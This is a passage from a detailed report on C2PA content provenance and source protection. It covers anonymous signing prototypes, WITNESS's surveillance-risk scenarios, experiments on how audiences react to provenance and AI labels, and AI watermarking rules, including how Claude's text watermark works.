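| Approach | Can readers link two files by one signer? | Can the issuer recognise the signer's certificate or credential? | Does it fit the current C2PA standard? |
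|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS credential | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | The original signature does, but the anonymised file does not |

A self-made certificate would suit an artist like Banksy, who wants people to recognise new work without knowing the artist's name. The artist could put the certificate on a website, so anyone could check that the website's owner had signed a picture. A self-made certificate would be a poor choice for the hospital employee, because it would not prove that she worked at the hospital or had a genuine phone.

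Paquin built prototypes of the two approaches that hide the signer from the issuer as well as from readers. The BBS prototype uses a demonstration issuer and a toy credential, so it shows that the components work together but doesn't establish that a news agency could run such a system.

The other prototype starts with a file signed in the ordinary way, using an X.509 certificate, the type C2PA requires. Software then converts the file into an anonymous version, which contains a proof that the content is unaltered and that the signer had a valid certificate from a trusted authority. The certificate's serial number, public key and dates stay hidden.

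If the maker of the employee's phone had divided its phones among 50 certificates, this would have helped her by preventing readers from telling which one her phone held. The proof can identify the authority or show only that the authority belongs to a trusted group. She would need the second option if her employer ran the authority.

Paquin calls this approach compatible with the current standard because cameras and issuers would not have to change anything. However, the anonymous file uses a custom assertion and a signature algorithm outside the standard, so existing verifiers would have to be modified before readers could use them to confirm that the file is authentic. The post gives no proving times, although the earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, said that initial experiments suggested the approach would be practical.

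The two versions also differ on when the certificate has to be valid. The draft required it to be valid at signing, while the March post refers to when software processed or anonymised the file. Under the later wording, a source who waited too long to process the file might find her certificate had expired. Revocation would also be harder, since ordinary revocation lists identify certificates by serial number and the proof hides that number.

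The source's protection also depends on who runs the software. In one of Paquin's scenarios, a news organisation receives a signed video from a confidential source and wants to share it without revealing her identity. If the newsroom converts the video, it still has the original file with her certificate, which investigators could seize. The newsroom never receives the certificate if she converts the video before sending it.

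The conversion does not let the newspaper hide the colleague's face, because its proof covers one exact file and would fail if the newspaper then blacked out part of the picture. Datta and colleagues describe how VerITAS could hide the camera's key and signature inside its own proof, but the published system does not. None of these prototypes hides both an anonymous source's identity and a bystander in the picture.

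### False originals and revealing scenes

A proof that a picture came from a signed original doesn't show that the original is genuine. If a camera signs a false image, every later proof about that image will be valid. An attacker could photograph a fake picture or, as Naveh and Tromer warn, feed one into the connection between a camera's sensor and its processor. They also point out that security researchers had broken the signing systems in some Canon and Nikon cameras by 2011.

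A correctly proven edit can also mislead. Datta and colleagues give the example of cropping Alice out of a photograph and claiming that Bob was alone. Somebody who wanted to embarrass the hospital could crop out an open exit beside the chained one. The proof would still be correct, and it would hide the open door just as it hides a colleague's face. An editor who had seen the original could catch this, so a newsroom has good reason to ask for the original even though keeping it puts the source at risk.

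The benchmarks measure time, memory and file size, which give little indication of whether a picture desk could use these tools on deadline. The VerITAS tests used random pixel values instead of photographs, which is reasonable for measuring speed but involves no editorial work. In 2016, Naveh and Tromer imagined a plugin that would record edits in an ordinary image editor and produce the proofs at the end. A journalist would need something like that, a camera that used the right hash, and a browser that could check the result.

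The published picture can also identify the source, even if the signature does not. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an edited image may still leak sensitive information that the edits do not cover. VerITAS publishes the original's metadata with each picture, including its time and location, because it is meant to prove when and where the camera took it. A capture time of 3:10 a.m. would again let the hospital consider only the 240 people on duty. The pixels outside the black rectangle would also keep their sensor noise, which could link the picture to the employee's phone.

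## Scenario studies and the experience of human rights groups

Human rights groups built some of the first apps for signing phone footage and have published some of the most detailed warnings about how signed footage could expose the person who filmed it. WITNESS helped release one such app in 2013 and later joined C2PA to influence its standard. In July 2026, it published seven fictional scenarios in which Content Credentials put people in danger. In one, a default setting reveals a filmmaker's name. In another, a pursuer uses an index of manifests to trace footage to the organisation that recorded it. Because the scenarios are fictional, they illustrate how exposure could happen without measuring how often it will.

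### Apps for recording proof

WITNESS works with people who film events such as the violent dispersal of a protest, the shelling of a residential building or an oil spill that poisons a river. The premise of this work, as Castellanos and Santos (2026) explain in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, is that people who can show what happened can demand justice. Those responsible can answer that the footage is fake or comes from another place or year. They may also have the power to arrest whoever filmed it.

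WITNESS and the Guardian Project released InformaCam in late 2013. According to WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), the app gathered metadata, tracked whether an image had changed, and signed it. The metadata included the phone's location, the direction it was facing, the light level, and nearby phone masts, Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth devices. A forger would have had to make all these readings agree. But they also recorded where the photographer had stood, and the Bluetooth list could reveal whose phones were close by.

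InformaCam developed into ProofMode, which works alongside the phone's ordinary camera. ProofMode keeps the metadata and signature in files separate from the video, so a user can publish the video and give those files only to a newsroom or a court. Users can also turn off location recording.

The International Bar Association launched eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015 to collect footage that courts could use. The app records the time, the location and nearby networks, computes a hash, and lets the user send an encrypted copy to the organisation's server. Staff can then testify that nobody has altered the file since it arrived. Photographs taken with the app were part of the evidence when a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity in 2018. Users do not have to give their names, but they have to trust the organisation with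 footage that shows exactly where they were.

Another danger is a search of the phone. In its 2019 report, WITNESS compared an ordinary camera app with Tella, an app for documenting abuses. Both can record extra metadata, but Tella encrypts it and keeps the pictures out of the phone's main gallery. This could protect someone at a checkpoint, though a soldier who recognised the app might ask why it was there.

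### From an option to an obligation

By 2019, many companies were making apps of this kind, and WITNESS interviewed some of them for *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. The report sets out fourteen dilemmas. One is that people could use the tools for surveillance. Another is that the tools could help some people be heard and silence others. Attaching a time and place to a video makes a witness easier to believe, but witnesses who fear being identified may decide not to film.

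The title plays on the internet phrase "pics or it didn't happen", with "ticks" being the British word for check marks. If viewers come to expect a tick on every genuine video, an optional feature can become almost compulsory without any law. *Privacy for C2PA signers* describes a possible future in which online platforms flag or prioritise files with a verified origin, much as trust on the web shifted from HTTP to the encrypted HTTPS. Browsers encouraged that shift by warning visitors about unencrypted sites. Most website owners want visitors to know who runs the site, so they gave up little privacy by getting a certificate, but an anonymous source would have much more to lose.

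Courts could add to the pressure. C2PA warns that judges and jurors who come to expect stronger proof may more often call on witnesses to authenticate footage, and asks "Who will take the stand?" The person who made a video might then have to appear in court, although a well-kept record like eyeWitness's could let somebody else testify to the video's history.

### C2PA's list of possible harms

WITNESS joined C2PA when it formed in 2021. In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025), two of its staff describe how WITNESS helped write the coalition's guiding principles and pushed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it now co-chairs. The task force examines both attacks on the system and harm that people could do with it. The blog Shostack + Friends, which reviewed C2PA's security documents, calls these "threats to the system" and "threats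 via the system". Stealing a camera's signing key is an example of the first, and a government using a valid manifest to find a photographer is an example of the second.

WITNESS led the harms assessment. The task force adapted methods from Microsoft and BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. WITNESS also held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The assessment lists 38 possible harms, according to Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory.

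For most of the harms, the task force rated how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect, how likely it was, how often it might occur, and whether it would fall mainly on vulnerable groups. The table shows C2PA's (2024) ratings for five harms that matter to anonymous sources.

| Possible harm | Severity | Scale | Likelihood | Frequency | Impact on vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
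| Laws that make journalists identify themselves, or misuse of manifest repositories to track content | High | High | Moderate | High | High |
| Misuse of repositories to enforce restrictive laws on expression | High | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | High |
| Fewer options for anonymity and pseudonymity | High | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high | High |
| Broad searches of provenance data, for instance by location | High | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High |
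| Loss of credibility for real media without credentials | High | High | High | High | High |

The task force based these ratings on judgment, through an internal process that drew on C2PA's own experts and WITNESS's earlier consultations. It did not attach probabilities to words such as "moderate". The evidence beside each entry is mostly an analogy. For example, C2PA supports the entry on journalistic freedom by pointing to "fake news" laws that make journalists register their identity on social media.

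C2PA describes the misuse of repositories in almost the same words in the table's first two rows but rates its likelihood differently in each. The higher rating may reflect the registration laws listed in the same row. A reader can't tell from the table how likely a state is to search a repository for a journalist. The ratings are more useful for deciding which harms deserve attention first, and C2PA expected to revise them as products came into use.

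### Which safeguards C2PA adopted

C2PA also published a list of safeguards for each harm. It wrote some of them into the technical specification, put others in guidance that product makers don't have to follow, and left the rest as proposals. The table shows the status of the safeguards most relevant to sources as of June 2024, according to C2PA (2024).

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| The core standard's own assertions cannot include explicit personal information | In the specification since version 2.0 |
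| Programs do not have to store manifests remotely, and repositories do not have to allow public searches | In the specification |
| Creators see a preview of the data and consent before a program signs it | Guidance |
| Creators choose whether to use a repository, whether others can search it for their work, and when to delete a manifest | Guidance |
| C2PA lobbies for laws that avoid misuse | Proposal |
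| Separate compliance checks hold products to C2PA's guiding principles | Proposal |

C2PA's conformance programme now provides some checks on products, but the rating it gave Google's camera app concerned security, not consent.

C2PA's safeguard for anonymous signing became weaker. In December 2021, C2PA listed anonymous and pseudonymous signing among the features that protect journalists, and noted that people without access to ordinary certificates could make their own. The 2024 entry on journalistic freedom omits anonymous signing and cites the ban on personal information instead. In the same version of the standard, C2PA started requiring signers of trusted files to have a certificate from an authority on its list, which it acknowledged could create barriers for small organisations and individuals. The change removed names from the core standard but made it harder for a community newsroom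 to sign under its own name, or an activist under a pseudonym, and have strangers trust the result.

C2PA also acknowledges that particular products could still cause harm. A program might add sensitive information automatically, and its maker might hide this "intentionally or unintentionally". The 2024 list of safeguards adds an entry on generative AI tools that make people sign in and then put their personal details into Content Credentials, but the ratings published that month do not cover it.

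Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory wrote that it was too early to tell whether C2PA's members would put these safeguards ahead of commercial interests. They also warned that companies that did not follow the guidance could still point to it as proof that they had dealt with human rights concerns.

### The seven scenarios

WITNESS launched its report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, with Jacobo Castellanos as lead author, in Geneva on 8 July 2026. About thirty experts reviewed the report, according to WITNESS's account of the launch, *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). A companion research paper presents the technical analysis behind the report.

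The method is to imagine someone with a motive to find or silence a person and to work out how Content Credentials could help. WITNESS groups the dangers into misuse by lawmakers and regulators, capture of the system's architecture, and failures in how companies build products. Besides the filmmaker and the human rights team, the scenarios include:

- a government that passes an "anti-disinformation" law and uses provenance data to track down a reporter who exposed its wrongdoing;
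- a local newsroom that works through a foreign partner to hide its part in an investigation, until the credentials reveal it;
- an anonymous maker of online videos whose credentials identify him despite his precautions;
- a person who is refused a role in verifying content because the government considers them ideologically unsuitable.

The last of these comes from *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026), by a lawyer who attended the launch. Mike Masnick's August 2026 Techdirt article, *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes the others and quotes the report at length.

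Scenarios are useful because they can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. The prosecutions of Reality Winner and others show only methods that investigators had already used. A software maker who reads the scenario about the filmmaker can change a setting before a real filmmaker loses her job.

A reviewer can confirm that each step in a scenario is possible without knowing how often the steps will happen together. If an exposure needs four independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, its probability is one in 16, and adding another such step would halve it. Yet the extra detail can make the scenario feel more convincing. A pursuer needs only one route to expose a source, however, so many unlikely routes could still add up to a serious risk. Nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate that risk.

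WITNESS led both the report and C2PA's harms assessment, so the report does not independently confirm the assessment. Their agreement shows that the organisation's concerns have been consistent. Other evidence, such as tests of real products, would be needed to show that those concerns are correct.

### The filmmaker's exported clip

In this scenario, a documentary filmmaker uses production software that adds Content Credentials because her international distributors require them. During installation, the software asks for her name, email address and country. By default, it attaches her account details to every file she exports, using CAWG's identity assertion. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it, and she would need to know the C2PA specifications to understand its wording.

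Near the end of production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad. She exports it without checking the credentials, so, in WITNESS's account, the file she sends includes her name.

The table separates what the standard already allows from what else has to happen.

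| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A file includes the filmmaker's name in signed form | Nothing new, since the standard already permits an identity assertion |
| The software adds her name to every export | A default setting chosen by the software's maker |
| She uses this software in the first place | Her distributors' requirements |
| Someone who could punish her reads the name | A recipient who publishes, forwards or loses the file with its manifest intact |

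Masnick presents the scenario as a danger of compulsory AI watermarking, but the distributors' demands are enough to bring it about, without a new law or an index of manifests. The woman's name is also in the signed metadata, not in a watermark. A legal mandate could put many more people in her position, especially those who would otherwise have avoided such software.

The core standard's ban on personal information would not help her because CAWG's identity assertion is a separate addition and C2PA's guidance on consent is not binding.

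The story ends before her employers or the authorities see the name. The press freedom organisation sees it first, and careful staff would remove the manifest before publishing the clip, but they would still know who she was. The software's maker could prevent this by leaving names out unless the user adds one to a particular export. WITNESS invented the software for the scenario, so the scenario doesn't show how many real products include names by default.

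### The human rights team's signing tool

In another scenario, the staff of a much more careful human rights organisation document war crimes in a conflict zone and keep their names and the organisation's name out of the footage they sign. The organisation uses the same signing tool in safer countries, but signs openly there because tribunals and monitoring bodies trust material that it vouches for.

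A state that wants to know who filmed the war crimes starts with the footage. The organisation has submitted it to a monitoring body, and it is now in a semi-public record. The footage's manifest contains the tool's signature. The state searches an index of manifests for that signature and finds dozens of other files that the organisation has published under its own name. It already knows the organisation works in the region, so it can guess who made the recording.

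Most of this is possible today, because every C2PA manifest names its signing program and includes a certificate. The organisation's public archive connects its name to the tool. This requires no new law, and nobody has to break encryption or obtain private records.

WITNESS treats services that index manifests as already available to the public. The World Privacy Forum had found few outside repositories by May 2025, so these services may still be limited. A large index would matter most to a state that didn't suspect any particular organisation. A state that already suspected a few could download a signed file from each one's website and compare the signatures by hand. Either way, the state would need a copy of the war crimes footage with its manifest attached, so the monitoring body could protect the team by publishing a copy without the manifest.

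How much the signature reveals depends on how many organisations use the tool. If 40 organisations document abuses in the region and only two use it, the signature narrows the state's list of candidates from 40 to two. If 30 use it, the state still has 30 candidates. An organisation with only four people in the region would be in particular danger, because identifying it would leave the state with four suspects.

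The team would therefore be safer with a signing tool that millions of people use, such as a phone's standard camera app, than with a specialist app for human rights work. This is awkward for groups that have spent years building such apps, because the apps with the best privacy features may also have the fewest users. The organisation could instead use separate tools for its open and secret work, provided that the tool for secret work had enough users.

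WITNESS describes a related danger from photographs that are harmless individually. A state could copy the manifests from months of an activist's photographs and use the recorded times and places to map the activist's movements. The state would need a store of manifests it could copy, and the photographs would have to record locations. Turning off location recording would prevent much of this tracking, even if the signatures still linked the photographs.

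### Red lines and continued support

WITNESS wants red lines and governance for provenance systems to be in place before harm occurs. Mahsa Alimardani, its associate director, told the launch meeting that "authenticity infrastructure cannot become surveillance infrastructure." Castellanos argued that new forms of governance might achieve more than any of the report's other recommendations, but that people spend the least time on them.

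The two detailed scenarios help explain this emphasis on governance, because in each, a product could follow the technical standard exactly and still expose someone. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory had already argued that human rights protections depend heavily on how companies decide to use a standard after it is finished. A rule against attaching names by default would help the filmmaker, but the human rights team would need other measures, such as limits on who may index manifests, which would be difficult to enforce against a foreign intelligence service.

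Governments are a harder problem because, as WITNESS points out, a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's specifications. WITNESS judges that a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand the consequences is a more likely danger in the near term than a deliberately repressive one. If that is right, explaining the risks to lawmakers could prevent some of the harm.

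No C2PA member other than WITNESS appears to have published a response to the report by early December 2026. *Privacy for C2PA signers* discusses some of the same issues, including the danger to people filming in conflict zones and at protests, but it came out four months before the report.

WITNESS still sees value in provenance. In January 2022, it described how a human rights defender might use a C2PA camera to show that footage of a war crime was raw and unedited (WITNESS, 2022). WITNESS's *It's Getting Harder but Not Impossible to Film, Verify and Preserve* (2026) presented the organization's work on C2PA as part of keeping evidence credible. At the Geneva launch, Castellanos called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and said that it needed safeguards to fulfil that potential, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

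By November 2026, Castellanos and Santos were also stressing that provenance could do little alone, because it helps only when the data is present and survives, and most content still has none. C2PA advises viewers not to dismiss a file for lacking credentials, because some people have legitimate reasons not to use them. The human rights team could follow every precaution and publish its footage unsigned, but it would then depend on viewers taking that advice.

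## Experiments on whether audiences distrust media without credentials

C2PA advises against dismissing unsigned files, which implies that viewers might otherwise do so. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by showing people the same footage with and without credentials in a feed where other items have them. The most closely related experiments had mixed results. Faulty credentials made people doubt true pictures. Labels on AI images made unlabelled pictures slightly more believable, which would help a source who left her pictures unsigned. But when researchers labelled some headlines as true, people became a little less willing to share the unlabelled ones.

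### Faulty credentials on true pictures

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on C2PA labels with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw nine pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed and rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each one and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same items again with an icon on each that opened a short history of where it came from and how it had changed. The researchers wrote these histories, mostly from fact-checkers' findings.

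The histories helped people recognise doctored pictures. Two of the items combined parts of different images, and average trust in them fell by about 0.7 points.

For about half the participants, the icons also marked some histories as "incomplete" (somebody had edited the file in a program that did not support C2PA) or "invalid" (somebody had tampered with the record). The table shows how average trust changed between the two rounds.

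| Provenance record | Items with a true claim | Items with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed where every record was normal | +0.05 (possibly chance) | −0.24 |
| Normal, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

The rows cover different items, so a fairer test compares people who saw the same item with different records. An incomplete record reduced trust in one true news article by 0.48 points more than a normal record did, and an invalid record reduced trust in another by 1.13 points more. Each figure comes from a single article and could be quite different for another picture.

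Both kinds of fault could affect an anonymous source. If a newsroom blurred a colleague's face in an ordinary editing program, the provenance record could become incomplete. If the source signed with a certificate she made herself, software following C2PA's older display guidance would have shown her signature as invalid. Participants often mistook a fault in the record for a fault in the picture, and one suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source".

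The experiment did not test missing credentials, because every item in the second round had an icon. Participants also got no explanation of "incomplete" or "invalid", and viewers who know the terms might react less strongly. But there was a small contrast effect, in which the same items with normal records gained 0.08 points more trust when other records in the feed were faulty. If people judge a label partly by the labels around it, they may judge a missing label that way too.

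### What people infer from a missing label

When a platform labels some false items, people may assume that it has checked the rest and found nothing wrong. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "disputed" warning on half the false headlines, while the others saw no warnings. On a 0-to-1 scale, the warnings lowered ratings of the labelled headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of the unlabelled ones by 0.011. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, about a fifth thought that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

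Researchers have since measured the same effect for AI labels as for fact-check labels. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users six real news photographs and six AI-generated or altered images, and asked whether each event had happened. Some participants saw labels on three of the AI images. The labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations.

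This effect is small, about two points out of 100. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance. The sample was too small to establish that the two rises differed, and it included few people over 55.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, which also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

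If the effect is real, AI labels would slightly help the hospital employee, whose unsigned clip would have no label. They would also help people who put false captions on real photographs. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a survey of 1,354 people, found that AI labels made participants more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports in its summary of the study that participants relied heavily on whether a label was there.

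Content Credentials can also mark a picture as a genuine camera capture, and a missing label might then count against a picture. Pennycook and colleagues tested something similar in a second experiment, in which they asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share. One group saw "FALSE" stamped on three-quarters of the false headlines, another also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true ones, and a third saw no stamps. Compared with the third group, people who saw only "FALSE" stamps were more willing to share unstamped headlines, while people who saw both kinds were less willing. Seeing both kinds reduced the odds of sharing an unstamped headline to 0.805 times those in the group without stamps. If 41 per cent of people would share a headline without any stamps in use, about 36 per cent would share it unstamped when both kinds were in use.

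This is the closest evidence for the claim that sources who withhold provenance data will lose credibility, but the experiment differs considerably from the case of a leaked video. The stamps gave a fact-checker's verdict on a story, whereas a camera's signature shows only how a file was created. The researchers also told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent of the headlines, and asked whether they would share the headlines, not whether they believed them. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing labels such as "Human-made" beside AI labels, which would be closer to the case of a leaked video. So would a test of Google's approach for the Pixel, which divides pictures into those with proof of how they were made and those without.

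### Uploads and platform labels

Pennycook and colleagues also show mathematically that a perfectly rational reader would draw conclusions from a missing label. The same reasoning suggests that distrust of unsigned media should depend on how many genuine files reach viewers with their credentials intact.

Suppose 1,000 disputed clips are circulating, half of them are genuine, and no fake has valid credentials. If 5 per cent of the genuine clips have credentials, 475 genuine clips and 500 fakes do not. A clip without credentials then has a 49 per cent chance of being genuine, barely below the 50 per cent for all the clips. If 90 per cent of the genuine clips have credentials, only 50 genuine clips lack them, and the chance falls to 9 per cent.

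Now suppose that cameras sign 90 per cent of the genuine clips, but platforms strip the credentials from nine in ten of those during upload. Only 45 of the 500 genuine clips still have credentials when viewers see them. An unsigned clip has a 48 per cent chance of being genuine, so the missing credentials would give a viewer who understood this almost no additional reason to distrust it.

Media files often seem to lose their credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" remove them, but gives no measured survival rate. A rate for each platform would show how informative a missing credential is there. Young and colleagues report that, from January 2027, a Californian law will require large platforms to retain provenance data where technically feasible. If platforms comply, more credentials will survive, and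 a missing one will gradually become more informative.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* describes rules on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn that require people to disclose realistic synthetic media that could mislead viewers. These rules don't label unsigned clips filmed on a phone. Ranking verified files above unsigned ones would be a much stronger measure, but *Privacy for C2PA signers* raises it only as a future possibility.

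Young and colleagues also predict that people may grow more sceptical of files without provenance as credentials become common, but they did not measure this. They currently recommend that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results, which would leave most unsigned files unmarked. If scepticism grows, they suggest, tools might also show that provenance "cannot be asserted", and viewers might need other evidence to judge footage such as a citizen's recording of human rights abuses. Feng and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a notice, though accurate, could make people doubt a true picture.

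### Accurate records that mislead

Viewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate credentials. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. In one, an attacker opens a real photograph in an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change. The tool then signs the new version with a truthful record that AI modified it. If a website reduces this record to a short label, viewers may think the whole scene is fake.

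Someone trying to discredit the hospital employee's photograph could do this to the published copy, whether or not she had signed the original. The experiments on AI labels suggest it might work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels on AI images made people less likely to believe and share the accompanying posts, even when their claims were true.

Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edit is and, where possible, a thumbnail of the earlier picture. A viewer could then see that the attacker had changed only a patch of wall. The drawback for a source is that the thumbnail may show something she cropped out.

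In another attack, someone creates an AI image, removes its credentials and watermark, and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera capture. The signature will pass until someone discovers the theft and the certificate is taken off the list of trusted signers. An attacker can also change the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata to make an old disaster look current. This works if a website displays that date without distinguishing it from signed data.

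To limit such mistakes, Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was unchanged since signing, and in all of them the file exactly matched the hash in a valid manifest. The analysis assumed that the file was created and signed in a secure online environment, so it does not apply to a phone that signs offline.

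A successful check may cover less of a file than viewers assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the check does not detect changes to any part the signer left out of the hash, which may include ordinary metadata. A source can therefore delete an unsigned location, but a forger can also replace it with a false one. The paper criticises some of C2PA's advocates for overstating what the technology can do.

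### Whether a newsroom can vouch for the picture instead

If readers trusted a newsroom's digital signature as much as a camera's, a source could stay unnamed without losing much credibility. No experiment appears to have tested whether they do by comparing media signed only by a newsroom with media whose credentials also reveal details of the source or her device.

The closest test of whether audiences distrust media without credentials is a study of news photographs, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 6,114 people in Norway, Britain and the United States previews of articles from two outlets in their own country, such as BBC News and The Sun in Britain. Some previews had no credentials and others had one of three labels. Participants then rated their trust in the outlet on a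 seven-point scale.

| Label under the photograph | Trust compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo | +0.13 |
| Logo with source, date, place and a note on edits | +0.29 |
| All of this, with how the outlet verified the picture and a fuller edit history | +0.50 |

More detail produced more trust. The largest increase, 0.21 points, came from the last set of details, much of which a newsroom could provide without identifying anyone, even when a source needs to withhold some details. The first label, little more than a logo, had a smaller effect and did not raise trust in the American outlets.

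The experiment can't show whether an account of the newsroom's checks would work without the date and place, because participants who saw that account also saw the other details. All the previews named the outlet, including those without credentials. Most of the photographs were uncontroversial pictures for financial stories, and nobody was claiming they were fake, whereas the hospital might claim that the employee's clip is.

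Trattner and colleagues also describe an internal BBC study in which credentials increased trust among 83 per cent of participants. Both this study and their own experiment suggest that a newsroom can benefit from adding credentials, but neither shows that readers trust a newsroom less for omitting them when rival outlets include them.

Readers may not pay much attention to where a photograph came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph, credited or uncredited, or a similar AI image, labelled or unlabelled. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter differed little between the versions. Participants were poor at remembering the picture's origin, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Demand and the outlet's perceived quality were both about 10 percentage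 points lower among people who believed the picture was AI, even when it was a real photograph. The researchers conclude that this belief caused the difference, but people who already think poorly of an outlet may also be quicker to suspect its pictures.

A newsroom could also tell readers why it is withholding a file's credentials. Researchers could test whether this preserves trust by adding one sentence under a genuine video: "The newspaper checked the original file and removed its credentials to protect the person who filmed it."

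## AI labels, provenance mandates and the law of source protection

The European Union, California, China and India now require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. None of the four requires a mark to contain the user's name, but a mark can show an investigator which company to ask for records. The laws that protect journalists' sources mostly limit what the authorities can demand from journalists, and may not cover records held by an AI company or a phone maker.

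### What AI tools write into their output

AI companies put signed credentials in files' metadata and invisible watermarks in pictures, sound and text. Google's SynthID watermarks cover "text, photos, audio and video", according to the United Nations University. OpenAI's watermarks focused on pictures and sound in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

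Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of SynthID's text method. A language model writes one word at a time, picking at random from the likely candidates. The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words in place of a random number. The Next Web (2026) describes this as a knockout tournament in which the model draws several candidate words and the key decides each round.

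A simplified version shows how detection works. Suppose the key gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidates and writes the one with the higher score. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four. A person who doesn't know the key picks such words only half the time. In a 500-word text where 200 words involved a real choice, the expected total is

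300 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.75 = 300

compared with 250 for a text by a person. Chance rarely moves the human total by more than about 22, so 300 would stand out. In a 20-word message with the same share of real choices, the expected totals would be 12 and 10, and chance could easily explain the difference.

The watermark test gives only a likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that neither the watermark nor its key lets anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. A company could use the same method to identify customers if it gave each of them a separate key, but Anthropic's description rules this out for Claude. The description does not establish what other companies' watermarks contain, and an image watermark can hold a number as well as a yes-or-no signal.

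Claude also attaches a Content Credential to supported files it creates or processes, such as PNG and JPEG pictures. Anthropic says this too shows only that Claude was involved. However, the C2PA standard requires every manifest to have its own random identifier. A company that stores that identifier with the customer's account can trace the file to the account, even though the file contains no name. Anthropic does not say in its descriptions of its marks whether it keeps such a record.

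### Sources who use AI to disguise themselves

The hospital employee might write to the reporter in her first language and have Claude translate the letter, or ask it to rewrite her English so that colleagues won't recognise her style. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the whole letter has a watermark. Proofreading leaves a much weaker one. Axios warned that proofreading alone could trigger detection, while Anthropic expects a handful of corrections to go undetected. Both can be right, depending on how long the text is and how much Claude changes.

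The watermark alone would barely reduce the number of people who could have written the letter, since so many people use Claude. But it would lead an investigator to Anthropic, as the decoded printer dots led the police to the manufacturer. An investigator with legal power could ask Anthropic which account had produced the letter, and the answer would depend on what the company still stored. If the employee had used a Claude account that the hospital paid for, the hospital might be able to find the letter there without asking Anthropic.

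So far, few people can test a text for the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers and researchers among the groups eligible for its detector. But anyone can check a file for a Claude credential with a free tool.

A mark can also make honest testimony look invented. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Masnick worried in an earlier article for Techdirt that a label meaning only "some AI was used" would count against some disabled people and people writing in a second language. The hospital could point to the mark and call the employee's letter fake. The newspaper could answer with her original only if she had given it to the reporter.

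AI labels can also mislead viewers when AI is used to hide a person's face or voice. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) replaced the faces of gay people fleeing persecution with those of volunteers, which kept the subjects' expressions visible. An AI tool that did this today would normally have to mark the film as altered. The mark would be accurate, but viewers who saw only a short "AI" label might think nobody had been interviewed.

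### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but a later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Anthropic had to mark the output of new models from August. By early December it listed 19 models that add watermarks, although six of them may not do so reliably under some settings.

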